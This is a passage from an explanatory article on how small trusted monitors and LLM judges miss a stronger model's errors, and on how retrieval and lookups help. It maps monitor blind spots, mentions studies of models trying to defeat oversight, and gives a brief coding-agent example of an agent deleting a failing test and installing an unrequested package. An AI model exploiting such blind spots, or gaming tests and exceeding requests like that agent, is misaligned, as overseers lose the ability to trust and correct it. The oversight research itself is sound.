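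In practice, errors are probably not spread evenly. A stronger model is more likely to be wrong about rare facts, and a small monitor is also less likely to know those. Suppose a set of reports contains 1,000 claims, and the monitor knows the facts behind 900 of them. The stronger model gets 1% of those 900 wrong, which is 9 errors, and 20% of the other 100, which is 20 errors. The monitor catches on average:

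0.8 × 9 + 0.3 × 20 = 13.2 errors out of 29, or 46%

This monitor can correctly answer 90% of the underlying questions, yet it catches fewer than half of the errors, because most of them fall in the other 10%. A test with randomly inserted errors would miss this, since nine-tenths of them would fall on questions the monitor can answer. Operators can measure the monitor more accurately by first asking it the underlying questions, then reporting its catch rate separately for those it gets right and those it gets wrong.

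### Lenient judges and strict judges

A judge that can't tell right from wrong may pass nearly everything or flag nearly everything, and there is evidence of both.

All eleven judges that Lin and colleagues tested overestimated the share of MMLU-Pro answers that were correct, by 11 to 22 percentage points. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, also found in three languages that judges without a reference gave too much credit to wrong answers. Adding a reference changed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, generally bringing the judges closer to human graders. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found a similar bias in scores. It tested 12 judges on 5,000 prompts, and their ratings clustered near the top of the scale. The paper's explanation is that most responses look good when a judge sees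 them on their own.

Krumdick and colleagues found that models acting as judges accepted wrong answers more often when they had written those answers themselves, and that this gap was particularly large when they had no human reference answer to compare against.

Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026), in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, found the opposite tendency. They studied models that keep learning from a stream of claims, each of which a judge must approve first. Two of the judges were small models run locally, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion). Many of the claims were about invented people, so no judge could have stored the answer. The rest were about real facts. Some of these were false, while others described a change that had happened in the experiment's imagined world. About half of the true claims came with a sentence from a trusted source. Each judge assessed about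 3,300 claims.

| Claim | Phi-4 accepted | Llama 3.2 accepted |
|---|---|---|
| False, about a real fact | 5.9% | 4.0% |
| False, about an invented person | 0.5% | 0% |
| True, about an invented person, with a source | 99% | 65% |
| True, about an invented person, no source | 0% | 0% |
| Changed fact, with a source | 30% | 40% |
| Changed fact, no source | 4% | 1% |

Both judges accepted few false claims, but they also rejected every true claim about an invented person that came without a source. The smaller judge was stricter about invented people and rejected a third of the true claims even with a source. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, accepted about 2 of 170 false claims in each run and rejected about 198 of 390 true ones. Nearly all the true claims it rejected came without a source.

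In both sets of results, missing knowledge left the judges with little or no ability to tell true from false. Phi-4 accepted none of the unsourced truths about invented people and almost none of the falsehoods, a balanced accuracy of about 50%. The judges in the MMLU-Pro test reached 56% on questions they couldn't answer, but accepted most of the right answers and most of the wrong ones. Something other than missing knowledge must have determined whether the judges tended to accept or reject.

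The way the material is presented probably has some influence. An answer to an exam question usually comes with reasoning that seems to support it, while a statement about a stranger's birthplace comes with none. In the experiment by Metales and Grabenheinrich, only some claims also had a source, and the judges were told in the prompt that any source given was correct, so they could reasonably have treated a missing source as a reason for doubt. The wrong answers also differed. Those in MMLU-Pro were mistakes that a language model had actually made, so another language model may well have found them convincing.

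A judge's instructions also affect whether its errors are lenient or strict. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), 81% of the judges' errors were lenient with a basic prompt, but only 52% with a much longer one. Accuracy hardly changed, at 96.6% and 96.0%, so the longer prompt mostly replaced lenient errors with strict ones. The choice of model made a similar difference, with lenient errors making up 87% of the total for GLM-5.3 and 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

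A reference answer can make a judge stricter. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge compared GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with official answers. It rejected 15% of the answers that human graders marked correct and accepted only 3% of those they marked incorrect. Some of the answers it rejected were consistent with the official ones but less specific.

An operator therefore can't predict from a monitor's size whether it will wrongly accept or wrongly reject unfamiliar claims, and has to measure both error rates on such claims. A monitor isn't much use if it accepts every unfamiliar claim or if it rejects every one. Suppose a report contains 200 claims the monitor knows nothing about, and 10 of them are false. Accepting all 200 would miss the 10 false claims, and rejecting all 200 would catch them but also flag 190 true ones.

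### Knowledge that has gone out of date

A monitor's knowledge may also be out of date. Suppose the button museum appointed a new director last spring, after the monitor's training data ended. The stronger model checks the museum's website and names the new director correctly. The monitor's training data names the old director, so the monitor flags the answer as an error, probably with a confident explanation.

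Trusted monitors are especially at risk of this because operators often choose older models for the role. The stronger model may have newer training data, access to the web, or both.

In an experiment by Metales and Grabenheinrich, Phi-4 was given a source and accepted 99% of true claims about invented people but only 30% of changed facts. It had no prior information about the invented people, so the conflict between the changed facts and its memory probably explains most of the difference.

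When a claim conflicts with a model's memory, the model also can't tell from the conflict alone which one is wrong. Metales and Grabenheinrich measured how much lower a probability a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, assigned to each claim than to its own answer. Filtering out the claims with a large gap removed 77% of the false claims about known facts, but also 75% of the genuine updates. A monitor that flags whatever contradicts its memory would therefore flag genuine updates about as often as false claims.

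Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether judges would set aside their own beliefs when given a reference answer. They took questions from four data sets and replaced the correct reference with a wrong one. The judge only had to decide whether a response matched the reference. For a question about a goalkeeper, the correct answer was Gianluigi Buffon, and the replacement was either another goalkeeper (Jens Lehmann) or a random person.

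Replacing the reference answers with random ones lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 27 to 49 percentage points, depending on the data set, while plausible replacements lowered it by 8 to 22 points. Most of the 13 judges' additional errors were false rejections, in which the judge marked a response incorrect even though it matched the new reference. Accuracy hardly changed when the new reference agreed with the judge's prior knowledge. The judges could therefore grade against a reference, but often didn't when it conflicted with that knowledge.

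It sometimes helps when a judge model relies on its own knowledge instead of the reference answer. Krumdick and colleagues gave judges some deliberately wrong references, and in a few cases a judge detected the mistake and graded the response correctly anyway. But a judge with outdated knowledge will reject a correct reference in the same way.

Larger models were not consistently better at following the reference. Qwen 2.5 32B was more affected than Qwen 2.5 7B, perhaps because it had stored more facts that could conflict with the reference. A small monitor that never stored the name of the museum's former director has an advantage here, because it can't raise a false alarm over that name.

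Newer models and longer thinking helped more than size. GPT-5 lost less than 3 points on every data set. Qwen 3 30B lost 13 to 49 points with random replacements, but its thinking version lost 2 to 14. Asking an older model to reason step by step was less reliable. It reduced GPT-4o's loss with plausible replacements on PopQA from 11 points to 2, but increased its loss with random replacements on science questions from 49 to 66. A firmer instruction to follow the reference helped on every data set but did not solve the problem.

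Outdated beliefs are only one cause of false alarms. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) gave seven judges a line stating a document's status and asked them to check whether answers relied on outdated text. The judges flagged between 2 and 37 of 42 correct answers. About three-quarters of their complaints about correct answers had nothing to do with whether the text was still valid.

Lee and colleagues also found that judges followed the reference more readily on facts that change quickly than on facts that rarely or never change. A monitor may therefore accept a new figure for a museum's visitor numbers last month, but resist a document saying that the museum has moved to another town after 90 years.

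## How much of what monitors miss is due to missing knowledge?

Missing knowledge accounts for nearly everything a monitor misses on some tasks and almost nothing on others. A monitor that doesn't know when a button museum was founded has no good way to catch a wrong founding year. But monitors also overlook errors they know enough to recognise, often because nobody told them what to check. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) separates these two causes from a third, which is that the monitor's input may not contain the evidence.

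### Dividing up the shortfall

Xu studied privacy monitors for an AI service with many customers. A user asks for something from their own record, such as a delivery address, and the assistant answers. The monitor reads the exchange and should block it if the answer came from another customer's record.

The best possible score depends on how different leaks look from clean exchanges. Total variation distance, or TV, measures this difference. Take any rule for flagging exchanges, and subtract the share of clean exchanges it flags from the share of leaks it flags. TV is the largest result that any rule can achieve. It is 0 if leaks and clean exchanges look exactly alike, and 1 if some rule separates them perfectly. Since balanced accuracy is one half plus half of that difference, every monitor obeys the limit

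balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV

If 40% of leaks show a value that no clean exchange could contain, and the rest look normal, the total variation distance (TV) is 0.4 and no monitor can score above 70%.

"Any rule" includes rules that depend on facts a particular monitor doesn't have. Xu therefore defines a second quantity, TV_H, which counts only the rules that a monitor could apply with the knowledge available to it. The shortfall from a perfect score then has three parts:

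irreducible = ½ (1 − TV)

knowledge = ½ (TV − TV_H)

utilisation = ½ + ½ TV_H − balanced accuracy

What a monitor misses can be divided into three parts. The irreducible part is what no one could detect from the input. The knowledge part is what the monitor would need more knowledge to catch, and the utilisation part is what it already knew enough to catch but didn't.

Suppose a monitor never raises a false alarm. Of every 100 faulty items, 20 look identical to sound ones, 30 require facts the monitor lacks, and it could catch the other 50 but flags only 30 of them. Its balanced accuracy is (30% + 100%) / 2 = 65%. Of the 35 points it loses, 10 are irreducible, 15 are due to missing knowledge, and 10 are due to failing to use what it knows (utilisation).

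### Two tests with opposite causes

Xu generated the exchanges from 40 kinds of record field, each with a pool of four interchangeable values, so that the total variation distance (TV) between leaks and clean exchanges would be known exactly. In the baseline test, a program drew two values from a pool and picked one at random as the user's. Any value was then equally likely to appear in a leak and in a clean exchange, so TV was 0. Nine models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, scored about 50%, the best possible accuracy when TV is 0.

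Two further tests each had a TV of 1. In the "designated value" test, a leak always showed one value that the experimenter had chosen in advance from the right pool. A monitor that knew the choice could score 100%, but general knowledge about addresses doesn't reveal it, so TV_H was 0. In the "wrong type" test, the leaked value belonged to a different kind of field. A user who asked for a delivery address might get "O+", a blood type. Xu assumes the models know enough to see that this isn't an address, so TV_H was 1.

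| Test | TV | TV_H | Models' average | Irreducible | Knowledge | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0 | about 50% | 50 | 0 | about 0 |
| Designated value | 1 | 0 | 49.8% | 0 | 50 | about 0 |
| Wrong type | 1 | 1 | 60.9% | 0 | 0 | 39.1 |

Missing knowledge accounts for the whole 50-point shortfall in the designated-value case. It accounts for none of the shortfall in the wrong-type case, where the best of the nine models still reached only 70%, while a 20-line program that checked whether the value was in the requested field's pool scored 100%.

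The designated value was chosen arbitrarily and no model could have learned it, so this test illustrates the part of the shortfall due to missing knowledge without showing how large that part is for real monitors. Xu also inferred TV_H for each test by reasoning instead of measuring what each model knew. An operator would have to measure what a real monitor knows before dividing up its shortfall.

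### Telling the monitor what to check

The original prompt told the models that they were the privacy monitor for a service with many customers, and asked whether the exchange was safe to release. It didn't mention wrong types. Xu then added a rule to check whether the value was the right type for the field and block the exchange if it wasn't. Across the seven models tested with both prompts, the average on the wrong-type test rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, which closed 61% of the gap. On the baseline test, the same rule left them at 49.2%, because the input lacked the evidence they needed and an instruction couldn't supply it.

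The remaining 16.2 points are unexplained. Xu suggests they could reflect limited capability or some further missing instruction. The response format may also have contributed, because the models had to return a verdict in at most 40 tokens, with no room to reason first.

Stronger models did not clearly do better. The rank correlation between the nine models' capability and their shortfall on the wrong-type test was 0.15 (p = 0.71). But with only nine models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be significant, so this analysis could easily miss a moderate link. Several of the most capable models were among the worst because they gave nearly the same verdict every time.

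Supplying a missing fact doesn't guarantee that a monitor will use it. In another experiment, Xu gave six models the user's true record alongside exchanges with a TV of 0. A leak now differed visibly from the record, so a perfect score became possible. Without a rule for comparing the two, the models averaged 68.2%, and one scored 49%. With the rule, all six scored 100%. Adding the record removed the irreducible part of the shortfall, but a utilisation shortfall replaced much of it until the models also had the rule.

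Xu also tried a rule without the extra information. All nine models had to imagine how the assistant would have answered if other customers' data had been different, and block the exchange if the answer changed, and they scored 50.4%. When seven of them also wrote down the imagined answer, it matched the real one only 1.2% of the time, mostly because they repeated the value they had read. When the system ran the request again with different customer data, the average was 65.8% without the rule and 90.0% with it.

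A rule helps only with the errors it covers. Some leaks appeared outside the requested field, in a detail the assistant mentioned in passing. Models that compared only the requested field between two runs caught 99.7% of leaks in that field but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere. Models that compared everything caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere, but they also flagged 75.7% of clean exchanges because the wording varied from run to run.

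The first version of the benchmark also shows that a monitor can appear to use knowledge when it doesn't. Xu wrote the pairs of values by hand, and two leading models checked all 40 fields and found no clues. But in 25 of the 28 pairs that could be ranked, the leaked value was the larger or later one. After Xu removed this pattern, the average for models with the true record fell from about 90% to the 68.2% above. The models had been getting some verdicts right just from how large or late a value was.

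### Why judges still fail on unfamiliar questions

These results can be reconciled with *No Free Labels*, in which judges graded much less accurately on questions they couldn't answer. The tasks need very different amounts of stored knowledge. Even a small model has learned that a blood type isn't an address, so it only needs a reminder to check. Many of the finance questions in *No Free Labels* depend on a particular accounting rule, which a reminder can't supply to a judge that hasn't learned it.

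The figures from Lin and colleagues allow a rough estimate for exam questions. Their judges fell 22 points short of perfect balanced accuracy on questions they could answer, and 44 points short on the rest. If knowing the answers would have closed that gap, then not knowing them explains 22 of the 44 points. For a judge that can answer half of the questions, the average shortfall is 33 points, of which 11, or a third, come from not knowing the answers. The share due to missing facts is probably smaller, because many of these questions also require reasoning, and the ones a judge can't answer tend to be harder in other ways.

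For checks on individual facts, the share of misses due to missing knowledge depends heavily on the monitor's size. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* tested whether models had stored 2,150 facts from Wikipedia by giving them the text that leads up to each fact and checking whether they could complete it. Gemma 3 failed to store 85% of the facts at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion, so the smallest model's errors were mostly due to missing knowledge. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro failed to store only 2% to 5%, so most of their errors were failures to recall stored facts, which would count as utilisation in Xu's terms.

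Training scorers of different sizes on the same data gives a more direct comparison between tasks. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, training reward models on the same 26 million pairs of better and worse responses. Reward models score responses so that developers can train other models to produce better ones. The table gives some of their scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), which tests whether a scorer ranks good responses above bad ones.

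| What the test covers | Qwen3, 0.6 → 8 billion | Gain | Llama 3, 1 → 8 billion | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 58.2 → 79.8 | 21.6 | 60.9 → 84.6 | 23.7 |
| Staying on topic | 79.4 → 96.4 | 17.0 | 89.3 → 98.4 | 9.1 |
| Safety | 84.4 → 94.0 | 9.6 | 87.3 → 96.7 | 9.4 |
| Following precise instructions | 40.0 → 49.1 | 9.1 | 45.6 → 66.2 | 20.6 |
| Mathematics | 71.6 → 77.0 | 5.4 | 59.6 → 77.6 | 18.0 |
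| Several equally correct answers | 34.0 → 72.9 | 38.9 | 43.1 → 81.2 | 38.1 |

In both families, the smallest scorer was within 10 points of the largest on safety but more than 20 points behind on factual errors. This fits the view that factual checks need more stored knowledge. But size also improves abilities other than factual recall. The largest gains were on questions with several correct answers, where a scorer must rate all the correct ones about equally and above the wrong ones. In the Llama family, scores on mathematics also rose nearly as much as scores on factual errors.

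Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, found another difference between tasks. They had a second model read each answer and measured the probability it gave to the answer's words. A low probability is a warning that the answer may be wrong. On trivia questions, a stronger second model gave better warnings. On MMLU, the set of exam questions, the difference in capability between the two models had no detectable effect (correlation 0.11, p = 0.72). MMLU also tests a good deal of knowledge, so comparing these results doesn't cleanly separate facts from reasoning. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters, and the second was usually at least as large as the first, so the result may not hold for a small monitor that checks a much stronger model.

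### Two cases where smaller monitors did well

When a task needs little factual knowledge, training can replace an explicit rule. One researcher tested this by fine-tuning Gemma 2 2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, which means training it further on a narrow set of examples. The researcher used only about 1,800 examples to train it to score insecure code 100 and secure code 0.

The aim was to recognise a misaligned model, one whose responses reflect harmful tendencies. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can produce such tendencies even on unrelated subjects. The researcher therefore made two versions of Gemma 3 12B, one fine-tuned on 5,000 examples of insecure code and the other on 5,000 of secure code. Both answered everyday safety questions, such as whether deli meat is safe to eat during pregnancy if it looks fresh.

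The small scorer gave the responses from the insecure-code version higher scores on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger prompted model, didn't separate the two versions. In one example, the scorer gave a misaligned response 47 and its harmless counterpart 12, while Sonnet gave both 15. Gemma 2 2B didn't separate them either before fine-tuning, so the ability came from the training examples. The responses often differed subtly, such as in how they described a risk, and the scorer could detect these differences without knowledge of the medical facts.

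However, the average difference was small, and the scorer had learned only a narrow skill. It gave a low score to a serious code flaw of a kind that its examples didn't include, while Sonnet flagged it. An earlier scorer, trained on other data, had detected only that a model had been fine-tuned, whether or not the fine-tuning was harmful, so the secure-code version was needed for comparison.

In a follow-up, the researcher trained the scorer further and gave it to a Sonnet-based auditor that was looking for hidden habits in versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. The auditor's success rate rose from 48% to 60% in a small first sample, but the overall gain disappeared in a larger one. The scorer helped with one habit that the auditor had struggled to identify and that was represented in the scorer's training data. It made the auditor worse at identifying another habit, which the auditor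 had usually found without help. It made no clear difference on two habits that weren't in its training data.

*ReplayRCA* (2026) tested supervisors that watched AI agents at work and could step in before a run failed. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which the paper describes as a small open-weight model, prevented 27.5 points of damage after allowing for the harm its own interventions caused. The best supervisor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, prevented 29.1 points, a difference that could be due to chance. These two supervisors also wrote the longest reasoning, about 8,700 and 5,900 tokens per check, compared with about 1,000 for GPT-6.1 Sol at its highest effort setting. But the earlier DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters and did unusually well for its size on Li's factual questions, so these results are weak evidence about monitors that store few facts.

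### The overall capability gap

A stronger model's errors can be harder to find even when the monitor isn't missing any facts. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models check one another's answers to mathematics, knowledge and logic problems. In mathematics, Qwen 2.5 72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3 32B. Weaker models more often contradicted themselves or made other surface errors, while stronger ones tended to make a mistake early and then reason consistently from it.

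Checkers that were better at solving the problems were generally better at checking them, but the benefit depended on difficulty. On medium-difficulty problems, the correlation between the two abilities was above 0.9. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65%, and on hard problems in the other two subjects it hardly improved with the checker's solving ability. The checkers often solved a problem themselves and compared the results, so they could reject a correct answer when their own was wrong. Zhou and colleagues found mistakes of this kind in 39% of the false rejections they examined on hard problems. An operator can't prevent these rejections by supplying more facts if the checker's reasoning was wrong.

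*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) studied simplified contests between an overseer and a model trying to defeat its oversight. Overseers generally did worse as the gap in overall capability grew, although how quickly their performance fell varied a good deal between contests. The study measured capability with a single rating based on how people compare models' responses. That rating reflects reasoning, fluency and much else as well as knowledge, so the results can't show how much of the decline came from missing facts.

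### Monitoring tasks by the knowledge they need

No study has compared all the common monitoring tasks on one scale, but the evidence supports a rough order:

| Stored knowledge needed | Monitoring task | What the monitor needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Very little | Finding wrong totals and contradictions | Arithmetic and the meaning of the text |
| Very little | Comparing claims with a supplied document or record | How to compare them; the document supplies the facts |
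| Common knowledge | Noticing a value of the wrong type | What addresses, dates and blood types look like |
| Common knowledge | Noticing that an agent is going beyond the user's request | What ordinary commands do |
| Moderate | Recognising harmful advice | Common dangers, and specialist facts for technical subjects |
| Moderate to high | Finding security flaws in code | The main kinds of flaw, and how particular libraries behave |
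| High | Grading exam or professional answers without a reference | The rules and facts of the subject |
| Very high | Spotting software packages that don't exist | The names of a large number of real packages |
| Very high | Checking obscure dates, details and references | The exact fact, or enough related facts to rule out the error |

Leaks of another customer's data don't fit in this order if the leaked value, such as an address, looks normal. Nobody can tell from public knowledge whose address it is, so a larger model would have the same problem as a small one.

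Many real jobs combine several of these tasks. A monitor that reviews a coding agent's work may have to notice that the agent deleted a failing test, that it installed a package nobody asked for, and that the package's name is one letter away from the real one. The monitor can catch the first two by reading the log and the user's request, but to notice the misspelled name, it has to know the real one.

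## Can looking things up make up for missing knowledge?

A small monitor doesn't need to have stored a fact, such as a museum's founding year, if it can look it up. But it still has to identify which facts need checking, find the right source and read it correctly. Even when given the right document, the best automated checkers reach a balanced accuracy of only about 80%.

Operators can supply missing facts in three main ways:

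- Retrieval fetches documents, such as the museum's history page, for the monitor to read.
- A reference answer is a correct answer to compare against, such as a profile that the museum's curator has approved.
- An exact lookup sends a name or number to a database, such as a register of museums or a package registry, and returns the matching record. A program can often do the whole check without a language model.

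### Why a lookup needs so little memory

In *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (2025, later retitled *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory*), Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues compare models that memorize facts with models that query a database. They use the same kind of counting argument as Allen-Zhu and Li to show that a model that memorizes attributes of people, such as birthplace and occupation, needs twice as many parameters for twice as many people.

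A model that queries a database only has to work out which attribute the question is about, copy the person's name into a query, and copy the result into its answer. Houliston and colleagues prove that a network with at most eight layers can do this for any number of people. The network size required depends on the number of attributes, not the number of facts.

They also trained networks of 2,000 to 600,000 parameters on invented biographies. To recall 95% of the facts from memory, a network needed about eight more parameters for each additional fact, or roughly one bit per parameter. When the networks could query a database, the required size stopped growing at about 1,000 facts. With fewer facts, the networks memorized the database they trained with instead of learning to query it, and did badly on new databases.

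The proof assumes a complete and correct database and a fixed format for queries. A monitor that searches the web has neither.

### What judges gain from seeing the source

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested the same judges on the same material with and without its source. One test used 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a collection in which people have labelled whether a document supports each claim. The three judges had balanced accuracies of 56.5% to 58.7% without the document and 77.5% to 79.5% with it. The worst judge with the document therefore beat the best judge without it by about 19 points, even though the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

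In one example, a system was asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house. It retrieved three passages and answered that they didn't contain enough information to tell. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

The LLM-AggreFact labels record whether the document supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. Without the document, even a judge with complete knowledge of the subject couldn't reliably pick the right label. The test therefore probably overstates how much a source helps with public facts that a strong judge has already stored. It also included no very small judges; the cheapest was Gemini 2.5 Flash.

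A judge can find nearly as many errors with a few relevant sentences as with the whole source. In a test on 166 answers to questions, Kumar and colleagues gave the judge only the three source sentences nearest each claim, about 11% of the text. It found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the full source, but false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. With the full source, requiring the judge to cite a numbered sentence for each complaint reduced false alarms to 2.88 and lowered the share of marked errors it found by only half a percentage point.

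The wrong document can be worse than none. In a related test, the researchers replaced the true source with a document of the same length that belonged to another question. The judge raised 12.4 false alarms per error-free answer with no document, 20.9 with the wrong one and 7.5 with the true source. (False alarms were lower in the earlier test partly because its prompt listed the kinds of error to look for.) The judge also found more of the real errors with the wrong document (76%) than with none (61%), but probably only because it flagged more text. Adding up to ten irrelevant documents to the right one did less harm, lowering recall by 2 to 5 points. An operator who isn't sure which document is right may therefore do better to supply several than to pick one.

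Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 specific predictions before running their tests. They tested 81, and only 32 met the standard they had set. The result for the most relevant 11% of the source failed to meet it because of the extra false alarms. The predictions that a source would help held up, but most of the numerical predictions from their theory failed. They recorded the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't yet confirm when they made them.

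A judge without the source can also make a model's answers worse if the model acts on its criticism. In one experiment, models revised their answers to prompts with strict requirements, such as a word limit. The original answers met 84% of the requirements, but this fell to 70% after the models revised them using feedback from a judge that had seen only the answers. When the models were told to revise without feedback, the revised answers met 87%, and with feedback from a judge that had also seen the requirements, they met 88%.

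### When a reference answer helps

A reference answer can replace the source for some tasks but not others. Kumar and colleagues tested this on summaries of news articles and on questions with a single correct answer. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| What the judge saw besides the output | News summaries | Single-answer questions |
|---|---|---|
| No source or reference | 56.5% | 64.5% |
| Source | 76.9% | 85.2% |
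| Reference answer | 55.2% | 91.9% |
| Source and reference answer | 61.8% | about 90% |

An article has many acceptable summaries, and each leaves out different details. The judge often treated a correct sentence as an error because the reference summary didn't include it. The judge flagged 70% of correct sentences when it had both the article and the reference, compared with 31% when it had only the article.

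The reference did better than the source on single-answer questions, partly because a correct answer usually repeats the reference. The share of false answers caught is a fairer comparison, and by that measure the reference did only slightly better, 88% to 85%.

A curator-approved profile of the button museum would settle the founding year if it included the date. But if the profile didn't mention the café, a monitor might flag a true sentence about the café as fabricated.

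### When the record is incomplete

Exact lookups work best when the database is complete. Checking the npm registry would have shown that dotenv-vault-lite, a package that 16 of 17 models accepted, does not exist. A missing entry in a register of museums is much weaker evidence that a museum does not exist, because the register may have left it out.

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* tested what judges do when a record has gaps. Its main experiment used 48 internet standards that had each been replaced by a later one. The judge read an answer that cited the old standard for a date after it had been replaced. It also saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards, but no sentence stating that one had replaced the other. In some conditions, it also received a line from a record of which standards were still in force.

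With a correct record, the judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. A simple program that consulted the same record would have caught all of them. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it wrongly listed 24 of the old standards as in force. The table shows how many of those 24 each judge caught, including when the researchers presented the incomplete record in other ways.

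| Judge | Texts only | Record says "in force" | Record says "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled as unverified | Warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |

Every judge caught fewer outdated citations with the incomplete record than with no record. In most of these cases, the judge passed the answer without comment. This happened even when the record's only statement was that it contained no replacement, which was true.

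A warning restored most of the lost catches for three judges, but it also brought back false alarms. With the warning, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 standards that a later document had updated but not replaced, the same number as with no record. It had flagged none of them with the unlabelled record. The judges seem to have gone back to relying on the texts instead of weighing them against the record.

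Gemma, the only one of the four judges with a published size, recovered the least, though one model isn't enough evidence that size was the reason. The results come from a single collection, but the drop also appeared when the researchers deleted a different random half of the replacements.

An operator can reduce this problem by treating a missing entry as unknown rather than as confirmation. A program can settle the claims that the record covers and send the rest to the monitor without the misleading line. Testing the monitor with some entries removed would also help, because a test with a complete record mostly measures the quality of the record rather than the monitor's ability.

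### Noticing, finding and reading

A lookup can fail at several steps. Suppose a monitor selects 80% of false claims for checking, finds the right source for 80% of those, and reads it correctly 85% of the time. The share it catches through lookups is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.85 ≈ 54%

The first step, noticing that a claim needs checking, is difficult because a monitor can be confident that a false claim is true. If it searches only when it is unsure, as in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, it will not look up such claims. Guo and Li's theorem implies that a checker with limited memory will confidently accept some falsehoods. An operator can avoid the problem by looking up every factual claim, but that requires more searches.

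Searches can also return the wrong material. In *CaseFacts* (2026), a model checked claims about US Supreme Court decisions and named the cases that supported its verdict. It scored lower with open web search than without, mainly because the search returned cases that were only loosely related or not on the benchmark's list. Part of the drop came from the scoring, which gave no credit for unlisted cases. The verdicts alone were about as accurate with search as without.

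A search that finds nothing can mislead a monitor too. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) describes a common failure in which a model searches briefly, finds no support and concludes that the claim is false. A monitor that made this mistake would flag the correct founding year of an obscure museum because it couldn't find the right page. Searching further can help but may also bring in irrelevant or conflicting evidence, so the paper adds a separate small network that estimates whether the evidence is sufficient and signals when to stop.

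A small general-purpose model may misread a document even when it has the right one. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) includes results for models that were given the documents in LLM-AggreFact's eleven data sets. Llama 3.1 8B averaged about 61 points, compared with 81 for Qwen 2.5 32B and 83 for Llama 3.1 405B. The smallest model trailed the largest by about 6 points on one data set and by 29 on another.

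Long documents are hard for larger models too. In one test by Kumar and colleagues, providing a long source document raised balanced accuracy on summaries only from 68.9% to 70.0%. A model may also reject what it reads, as Phi-4 did with most changed facts even though it had a trusted source.

More searching won't help if no source the monitor can reach contains the fact. The only evidence of the museum's founding year might be a letter in its own archive, or several websites might have copied the same wrong date from one another.

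### Small fact-checkers and the cost of checking

Training a small model to compare claims with documents makes up much of the difference in reading skill. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) lists the leading results on LLM-AggreFact as of November 2026. A specialised model with 9 billion parameters, nimble-v4, had an average balanced accuracy of 77.8%, and its 27-billion-parameter version had 79.5%. The paper's own three-model system also scored 79.5%. A small monitor can therefore come close to the best results if someone supplies the source.

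All of these checkers still make many mistakes. When used alone, the two cheaper models in the combined system each accepted about 89% of supported claims but caught only about 67% of unsupported ones. Every leading system scored about 60% on ExpertQA, one of the eleven data sets. Specialised training may not carry over to new material. *FISCAL* (2025) presents a financial fact-checker with 7 billion parameters that competes with open models of more than 100 billion, but its accuracy on the financial data set Fin-Fact was only 63%.

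Small checkers are cheaper to run. The checker in *InFi-Check* (2026) cost a third to a sixth as much as leading closed models. *ClaimCheck* (2025) combines small Qwen 3 models with web search and costs about $1 per 100 claims, compared with $3 for GPT-4o with search.

Using a smaller model as the monitor doesn't make web searches cheaper. *VEX-Bench* (2026) estimates that checking an article written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost 17.9 cents, 13 times as much as writing it. Web searches accounted for 11.5 cents of that, or between four and five searches at 2.5 cents each. Even if the monitor cost nothing to run, checking the article would cost eight times as much as writing it.

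Exact lookups are far cheaper than language models. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), programs that check scholarly references by fixed rules run locally for a fraction of a cent per reference, about a hundredth of the cost. One of these programs did about as well alone as when a language model used it as a tool. It makes sense to run such a program first wherever a suitable database exists, and to save web searches for claims it can't settle.

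### Models with an external memory

Some researchers build the lookup into the model itself. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) moved 54.6 million facts from Wikipedia into a database and trained a model to query it when a fact was needed. Training did not score the model on how well it predicted the retrieved values, so it did little to make the model memorize them.

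On a test of how many statements in a biography are correct, the 382-million-parameter database model scored 31.9%, compared with 14.0% for an ordinary model of the same size and 34.0% for Llama 2 7B, which is 18 times larger. In a comparison using 355-million-parameter models, the database model wrote more accurate biographies than a model with ordinary retrieval, but it scored lower on completing short factual statements, with 58.7% against 75.8%. Small models with ordinary retrieval often had trouble using the retrieved passages, and irrelevant text could distract them.

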